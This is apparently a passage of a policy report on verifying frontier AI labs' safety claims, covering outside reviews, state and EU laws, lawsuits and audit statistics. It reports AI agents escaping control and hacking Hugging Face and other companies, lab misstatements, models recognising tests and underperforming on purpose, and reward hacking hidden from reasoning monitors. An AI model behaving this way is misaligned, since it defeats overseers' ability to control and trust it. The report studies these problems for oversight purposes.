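| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's test scores and answers, plus ten business days of model access | Could review and edit the summary |
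| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, October | The internal report only | Could redact or veto the review |
| Speed of Anthropic's research, November | The private report, internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information |

METR wrote the first draft of the Mythos 5.1 summary in Anthropic's system card without pay. Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

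A lab may have the power to interfere with a review and not use it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have blocked the review but redacted nothing, and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic had weaker formal power over the November assessment but removed most of the key evidence. Readers need to know both what the contract allowed and what the lab did. If a lab had vetoed a review, the public might never have learned that it existed.

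Jurkovic and colleagues add that they began their work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

Labs can also describe their own tests too broadly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview implied that testers had tried to defeat its whole monitoring system. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected it to say that the tests covered one key component.

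## Who is required to check frontier labs' safety claims?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier lab to let outsiders test its safety claims. California makes the largest labs publish safety rules and follow them. New York will do the same from January 1, 2027, and Illinois will add a mandatory audit a year later. In the European Union (EU), the regulator can already demand access to a model. These laws differ in what a lab must state, who checks it, what the checker can see, and what the penalty is for a false statement.

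### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law therefore doesn't cover a claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

The main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, such as deciding when a model's abilities become dangerous, protecting unreleased models from theft, and managing the risks of using models inside the company. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators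 were involved".

The section requires a lab to describe its approach to using outside evaluators and report the extent to which they took part, but it doesn't require the lab to use any. A lab could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved. The section also doesn't define "extent", so a lab might name METR without disclosing how long METR had the model or who could edit its summary.

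SB 53 does not assign anyone to check the published documents. About every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, but the section that requires this gives the office no right to test the models. The law firm Akerman writes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a lab follows its own framework. Labs may also redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could demand it later.

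The law prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a lab manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption might cover a case like Anthropic's description of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview's monitoring, which Anthropic corrected after three days. The original wording could have misled readers, but a prompt correction would be evidence of good faith.

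A claim can also be poorly supported without being false, as with Anthropic's February claim about automated research. SB 53 has no equivalent of the FTC's substantiation rule, so making a claim without evidence is not in itself a violation.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A developer counts as "large" only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

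### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Because SB 53 makes a lab's own framework binding, anyone can compare the framework with what the lab later publishes. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, did this in 2026 and accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for the risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, but none of their system cards mentions a tier.

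OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level. OpenAI says the newer framework explains how its existing practices fit particular regulations.

This answer is plausible on hacking, where OpenAI published an assessment, though under a different scale. It is weaker on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments a lab makes under its framework. If OpenAI assessed loss of control, the result should have been in the system cards, and if it didn't, it seems to have broken its own rule. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had earlier, in February, accused OpenAI of not keeping its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. No court has upheld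 either of the watchdog's allegations.

SB 53 also barely addresses some serious failures. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

### New York from January

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's law and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules.

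New York's AI safety act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Their developers must publish a transparency report for each model. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and register with the state.

Unlike California, New York has created an office to oversee its law, the RAISE Act. The office made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It opened its registration website on November 10. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York City's weak enforcement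 of its hiring law showed that staffing matters. What the state office can see inside a lab will depend on how the department uses its rulemaking power.

Like California, New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's deadline is 72 hours. The reports are exempt from its public records law, so the state could learn that a lab's published safety claim was wrong while customers still believed it. The definition of an incident includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, may not qualify.

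The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports.

### The EU's rules and its optional code

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

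A lab can show that it complies with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A lab that signs this chapter gives the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model. A lab may skip this evaluation only if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed, or if the model is demonstrably about as safe as one already shown to be safe.

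Both exceptions are sensible but open to abuse. The first avoids wasting the time of a small number of specialists on repeating a full evaluation for a minor update. But the lab initially judges whether two models are similar enough, and it has a reason to say they are. The second makes sense because good evaluators are scarce, but a lab could make its search fail by offering too little time or insisting on terms that no careful evaluator would accept.

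The Code is unusually specific about the access evaluators may need. It lists the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, the scores it gives to possible next words, and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters for checking claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because safeguards can make a model refuse to help build a weapon even when it is able to help.

Article 92 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when a lab has supplied insufficient information. Of the arrangements described here, this comes closest to the highest level on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of auditor independence.

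Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a lab that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum is 3% of the lab's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. But the offence concerns answers to the Commission, so it doesn't directly cover a misleading sentence in a system card that the Commission never asked about.

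### Testing by the US government

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before public release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

Events that month made the framework look less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

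This framework could give government testers better access than most outsiders get, but the public can't tell whether it does. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). If a lab announced that the government had tested its model, the claim would be *untestable* for the public, who would not know which dangers the testers looked for, what they found, or whether the lab changed anything as a result. There is also no published rule on what happens to a lab that misleads the testers.

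Congress could replace the arrangement with a law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive AI bill, but it had not passed by mid-November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", but the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026).

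### When a safety claim deceives customers

A state can also challenge a safety claim under general consumer law, much as the FTC does under Section 5. The state presents evidence that a company's public assurance was misleading and asks a court for penalties or an order to stop. The assurance does not have to concern a catastrophe, so states can challenge promises that SB 53 does not cover.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed in October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes their allegations that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built safety protections for children into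 ChatGPT, would continue to improve the model and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

A complaint that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed under the state's deceptive-practices law shows what kinds of statements such a case can use. PPC Land reports that it quotes OpenAI calling safety "core to our mission", which may be too vague for a court to test. It also quotes advertisements that told parents ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections". A court could test that claim much more directly, by examining whether the protections existed and whether they were ever off.

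Some of Florida's evidence fits its allegations less well. To challenge OpenAI's claims about reliability, the complaint cites a study in which about 45% of chatbot answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. The figure covers several companies' chatbots, so it is not ChatGPT's error rate, and it does not measure the protections for teenagers.

### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

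California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used consumer law on November 16 to challenge claims much closer to those in a system card. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. The opening page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

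OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the attack, including by publishing technical and independent reports.

California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI kept more than 50 incidents from the public. That alone would not prove deception. The state's case would be stronger if OpenAI had implied that the 27 were a complete list, and weaker if the undisclosed incidents were trivial.

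The case also tests how much access a subpoena gives. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and now alleges that the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information. A subpoena gives an investigator a legal right to documents, but the investigator may still need a judge to enforce it, which can take far longer than a lab needs to release its next model.

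California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with court orders, restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $50,000 if the court counted 20 misleading statements, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

### Duties to disclose and duties to be audited

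Disclosure requirements make a lab publish a claim or send it to a regulator, while audit requirements make it let someone else check whether the claim is true.

| Regime | In force in December 2026? | What the lab must disclose | Whether an outsider must check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | A framework, a report on each model, and critical safety incidents (to the state) | No |
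| New York's RAISE Act | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Much the same | No |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Much the same | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, but the Code is optional | A framework, model reports and serious incidents, to the AI Office | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions |
| US access framework | Yes, but voluntary | Unknown | Government testers, if the lab takes part |

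The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Midas Project's complaint partly supports this, because without SB 53 OpenAI might never have published the framework, and nobody could have noticed that the tiers were missing. But if OpenAI had published a tier of one for loss of control, readers of the system card could not have told whether the correct tier was three.

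Illinois's law is the first in the United States to require an outside audit of frontier labs. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists requirements for the auditor's access and for publishing the results. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and later violations up to $3 million.

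The lab still chooses and pays the auditor, as HireVue and pymetrics did. The audit covers whether the lab follows its framework, which is a process claim. If the framework commits the lab to a particular test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the lab ran it. The law does not clearly require the auditor to assess whether the test was hard enough to reveal the danger.

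## What would a convincing audit of a lab's safety claim need?

To judge whether a lab's test was hard enough, an auditor has to start from the lab's claim. A typical claim might be, "This model does not give meaningful help with a catastrophic attack." This wording is untestable because two honest experts could look at the same results and disagree about whether the claim was true.

### Turning the claim into a test

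The lab and the auditor would first have to agree on at least five details.

| Missing detail | One possible answer |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | The version released on March 1 |
| Users | Science graduates with no training in weapons |
| Safeguards | Two tests, one with the public product's safeguards and one with none |
| Comparison | Similar people with a search engine and no AI |
| Threshold | The share who complete the test tasks rises by less than 10 percentage points |

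"Catastrophic" needs a definition too, and the one in California's SB 53 would do.

The auditor should test the model without safeguards because the result determines what else needs checking. If the model can't help with misuse even then, it hardly matters whether someone can defeat the safeguards. Otherwise, the safety claim depends entirely on the safeguards, and on nobody stealing the model and running it without them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses in separate chapters what the model could contribute to misuse and how well the safeguards work.

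A lab that compares each new model only with the previous one can miss a large cumulative increase. Suppose each release raises the success rate by 5 points, and the threshold is a 10-point rise. Every model passes, but after five releases the rate has gone from 10% to 35%. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as people working without AI, would reveal the increase.

The threshold determines how many people the study needs. If a fifth of participants succeed with or without the model, the auditor needs about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of ruling out a 10-point rise. With 50 in each group, the auditor couldn't rule out a 13-point rise even if both groups had identical results.

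Testers also can't ask volunteers to prepare a real attack, so they have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills. A larger study doesn't make those tasks more realistic, so the auditor has to argue separately that someone who fails them would also fail to prepare a real attack.

### The rule of three

If the model could help an attacker, the auditor next measures how often it does so despite its safeguards. Suppose the auditor sends it *n* dangerous requests and every answer is safe. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants the largest failure rate reasonably compatible with the result, and the usual cut-off is a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

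| Trials, all safe | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

An auditor needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to support an error rate below 1 in 100,000, the rate Pieces advertised for severe errors in patient summaries. If one trial fails, the auditor needs about 474,000 trials in total.

Someone also has to grade the answers. At five minutes each, 300,000 answers would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A program would have to do most of the grading, and programs make mistakes. If the program misses one dangerous answer in five, 300,000 apparently clean trials count as only 240,000, and the bound rises to 1 in 80,000.

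The trials must also be independent. An auditor could write 300 requests and have a program reword each of them 1,000 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a request, the 300,000 versions amount to only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1% rather than 0.001%.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is low enough depends on how many dangerous requests the model receives. A million such requests would produce about ten dangerous answers.

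### Attackers choose their requests

The rule of three applies only to requests like the ones the auditor sampled. If the auditor samples from ordinary use, the result provides very little evidence about deliberate misuse.

Suppose one odd phrasing defeats the safeguards every time but occurs in only 1 in 10 million ordinary requests. A random sample of 300,000 requests has a 97% chance of missing it. The auditor would then report a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, which would be correct for ordinary users. But an attacker who learns the phrasing would succeed on every attempt.

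An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, someone who automates 100,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. A lab can block accounts that behave like this, so the auditor should test the blocking as well as the model.

For deliberate misuse, counting attackers makes more sense than counting requests. Suppose 20 skilled teams each spend 100 hours trying to get dangerous help and none succeeds. By the same reasoning as before, up to about 14% of such teams could still succeed in the same time. That figure is much higher than 1 in 100,000, but it is a better measure of this risk. It doesn't cover teams that spend 1,000 hours or use techniques invented after the test.

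In its chapter on safeguards, Google's report similarly separates "coverage" from "adversarial robustness", which is how well safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor needs access to run these tests, and readers need to know how much access the auditor had. In their 2026 proposal for auditing frontier labs, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

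| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, and conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended start for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at company-wide risks | The near-term goal for the leading companies |
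| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider review of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

For the sample claim, an AAL-1 auditor might attack the model through an account the lab provides and read the lab's summary of its volunteer study. The auditor would have to trust that the lab had provided the version it sells. An AAL-2 auditor might also examine the raw results and interview the staff who ran the study. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out deliberate deception by the lab.

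Under the proposal, auditors' access depends on the level and scope of the audit. It can include the model's internals, the training process, staff interviews, and records of governance and computing use. Auditors should also be able to choose their own measures and change the scope when they find a problem. An auditor limited to the lab's preferred tests would be in much the same position as the team that agreed not to question pymetrics' use of the four-fifths rule.

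Auditors need enough time to use their access. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, which at eight hours a day is too short for a 100-hour attack exercise. Brundage and colleagues recommend different schedules for different parts of an audit. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic in-depth reviews. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would run continuously on whatever changes fastest.

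They also want auditors to examine the whole company. They call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw conclusions about the total risk. For the sample claim, an auditor could find that the safeguards hold against every attack, while a weakness in the company's data centre lets a thief copy the model and run it without them. Or the lab could have a good test for dangerous abilities but allow a manager to approve a release before the results are in. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

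Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems or might sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the practical problems well, but they also stand to gain from more auditing.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect signs of a test and behave differently, whereas X-ray software gives an image the same score whether it comes from an auditor or a patient.

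Suppose a model recognises 95% of an auditor's scenarios as tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real. In 1,000 tests, the auditor would see about five failures, a rate of 0.5%. If the model takes every situation in actual use to be real, its failure rate will be 10%, 20 times the rate the auditor measured. More tests of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident in the 0.5% figure.

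A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In the Anthropic incidents, models attacked real systems after writing that their surroundings were simulated. An auditor therefore has to find out how a model behaves both when it thinks its surroundings are simulated and when it thinks the stakes are real.

For the sample claim, the main worry is that the model might hide what it can do. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposes an indirect check. The researchers tested whether Gemini models could work out facts about their own situation and use them, and whether they could reason their way around oversight. A model that fails at both is very unlikely to be able to deceive its developer, whatever its goals.

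This argument works only while models fail the tests, so it becomes less useful as they improve. A capable model might also fail on purpose, although it would need the awareness the tests are meant to detect. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, much as Anthropic did when it restarted its models partway through the incidents. They can also train a copy of the model to do its best on dangerous tasks, to see whether it has abilities it had not shown. This is a form of "elicitation", the specialist term for trying to bring out a model's full ability. Both methods need much more access than a customer account provides, and the second requires permission to modify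 the model.

### Updates, and use before release

Labs change their models and safeguards often. If a lab updated its product every week, an auditor who repeated the 300,000 trials after each update would run 15.6 million a year.

A smaller test repeated after each update can detect large increases in the failure rate. If the rate had jumped to 1 in 1,000, an auditor who ran 3,000 trials would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The chance would be only 14% if the rate had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. A full audit could therefore state which kinds of update invalidate its findings, and auditors could use the smaller test to check for sudden breakdowns between full audits.

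A lab may use a model for months before selling it. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that a Gemini model broke into three companies during testing. An audit timed for the public release would have come too late to prevent that. Labs may also run internal models without the safeguards in their products, as Anthropic did in the tests that led to its incidents.

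The sample claim, even in its testable form, covers only the public version of the model. The lab would have to make a separate claim about what the model could do when used by the lab's own staff and software agents, and an auditor would have to check that claim before the model was widely used inside the company.

### When training hides the evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and auditors read it for signs of cheating or deception. Reading it is useful only if it accurately reflects what the model is doing, and training can make it less accurate.

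Google gave an example in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report.

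| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks it did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving, when it was probably cheating more. If the signs of hacking in the solutions track actual hacks, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled, from 112 to 459.

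Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any model Google sells, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But an auditor who has only the finished model can't tell whether its reasoning mentions no shortcuts because it takes none or because it learned in training not to mention them.

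To tell the difference, the auditor needs the training records, which show what the lab rewarded and penalised. Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An auditor could check this claim about its training process, and should, because a penalty can reach the reasoning by mistake, as it did in the accident. The auditor should also compare what the model wrote with what it did, such as the code it changed.

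The tests available at release may also miss the problem. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. If such methods work on the largest models, auditors might be able to use training records to predict where the evidence is likely to be distorted.

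### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that is much easier to check than the sample claim. Anthropic explained in its reply why checking the measure would not be enough.

Labs build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or fragment of a word, in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, the lab has it attempt tasks and rewards good results. Perplexity measures only the first stage. On a text the model has not seen, the tester records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

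loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's figures on November 22 and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that labs would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

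The figures suggest that some kind of limit could matter soon. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Between those points, the typical probability of the correct token rose from roughly 37% to 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

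An outsider could in principle check such a figure exactly by running the same model on the same text, but OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code as the test text, so their results are not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models also divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, a loss of 1.0 per token for the first is the same as 0.8 for the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct for the difference in tokens.

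Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could quite easily build a shared dataset for all the labs. It could work like NIST's face recognition tests, but with hidden text instead of hidden photographs.

A capability limit would reverse the usual incentive to cheat. A vendor in a face recognition test wants to look good, while a lab under a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors review the training methods and data, and use elicitation to look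 for hidden abilities.

Even an honest, comparable loss figure would leave out much of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's December 4 response, publishes the company's loss curve and describes the drawbacks of using loss as a limit, mainly that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (The Rupture Brief and Lorica, 2026) gives the example of three OpenAI models that have nearly the same loss but different scores on an index of general capability: 127 for GPT-4o, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3.

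Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already raised a related problem with laws that assume progress comes from scaling up pretraining.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading labs' models follow the same pattern, a strict limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, and labs under a limit would have more reason to improve the later stages of training.

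Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems, including the difficulty of linking a perplexity score to decisions about particular dangers. That difficulty is decisive for the sample claim, because a model's average success at predicting code doesn't show whether it would help someone plan an attack. An auditor could still repeat the tests for dangerous abilities when perplexity falls suddenly. Larsen and colleagues support the limit despite its gaps, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki's essay doesn't name one. Kaplan's reply mentions independent testers and evaluators embedded in the labs, though, according to The Rupture Brief.

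### Objections to audits this deep

Some object that auditors might leak trade secrets or dangerous information. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive material with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest letting only some of the auditors see the most sensitive records, on site and under strict nondisclosure agreements, or using AI to summarise records that are too sensitive to share. These precedents show that other companies accept the risk, but not how often auditors leak. AI summaries also require the auditor to trust the system that writes them. Many of the tests described above expose less, since an auditor can send a model 300,000 requests without holding a copy of it.

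The cost is harder to estimate. If AAL-1 is the best current practice, no completed audits at higher levels can serve as a guide to price. Brundage and colleagues want funders to help make AAL-3 and AAL-4 "cost-effective", which implies that they are not yet. Even a $5 million audit would cost less than 1% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws. That suggests large labs could afford one, but it doesn't show that the benefits would justify the expense.

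The shortage of experts seems a more serious objection, and the evidence mostly supports it. METR appears repeatedly in the public record of outside reviews, and it can't examine every model from every lab. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the auditing profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges. They propose accrediting auditors by speciality and drawing teams from several organisations when no single one has all the skills. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI meant to lead towards embedded evaluations. More arrangements like this would give more people experience, though embedded auditors may grow close to the company they check.

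Labs can also object that an audit would delay a useful product while competitors move ahead. OpenAI said that it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief. Auditors could shorten the wait by reviewing governance and security in advance, leaving only the new model to test before release. It isn't yet clear that this would be fast enough. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came out weeks or months after the models they covered were in use. A lab would have to delay its release substantially to wait for a review like that, or release the model with only its own assurance that the safety claim was true.

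The most troubling objection is that an audit could make people trust a dangerous model. Pollution audits in Gujarat offer good evidence for this from outside AI, since certified auditors reported far more factories within the limits than repeat checks did. Anthropic has also admitted that its pre-release testing did not reveal the severe misalignment behind its incidents, and an outside audit using similar tests might well have missed it too.

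Brundage and colleagues would address false assurance by stating the level of each audit and the conditions under which its findings hold. They also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. These statements may not help much if a lab overstates what its audit covered, as HireVue did. Payment reforms would reduce the pressure on auditors to please the lab, but an auditor could still lack the skill to find the problem.

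The oversight body could measure how well auditors find flaws. It could plant a known flaw in some models, such as a phrase that turns off the safeguards, mix them with unaltered ones, and give them all to auditors who don't know which is which. If the auditors found 12 of 20 planted flaws, their sensitivity would be 60%, and readers would know how much to trust a report that found no flaws.
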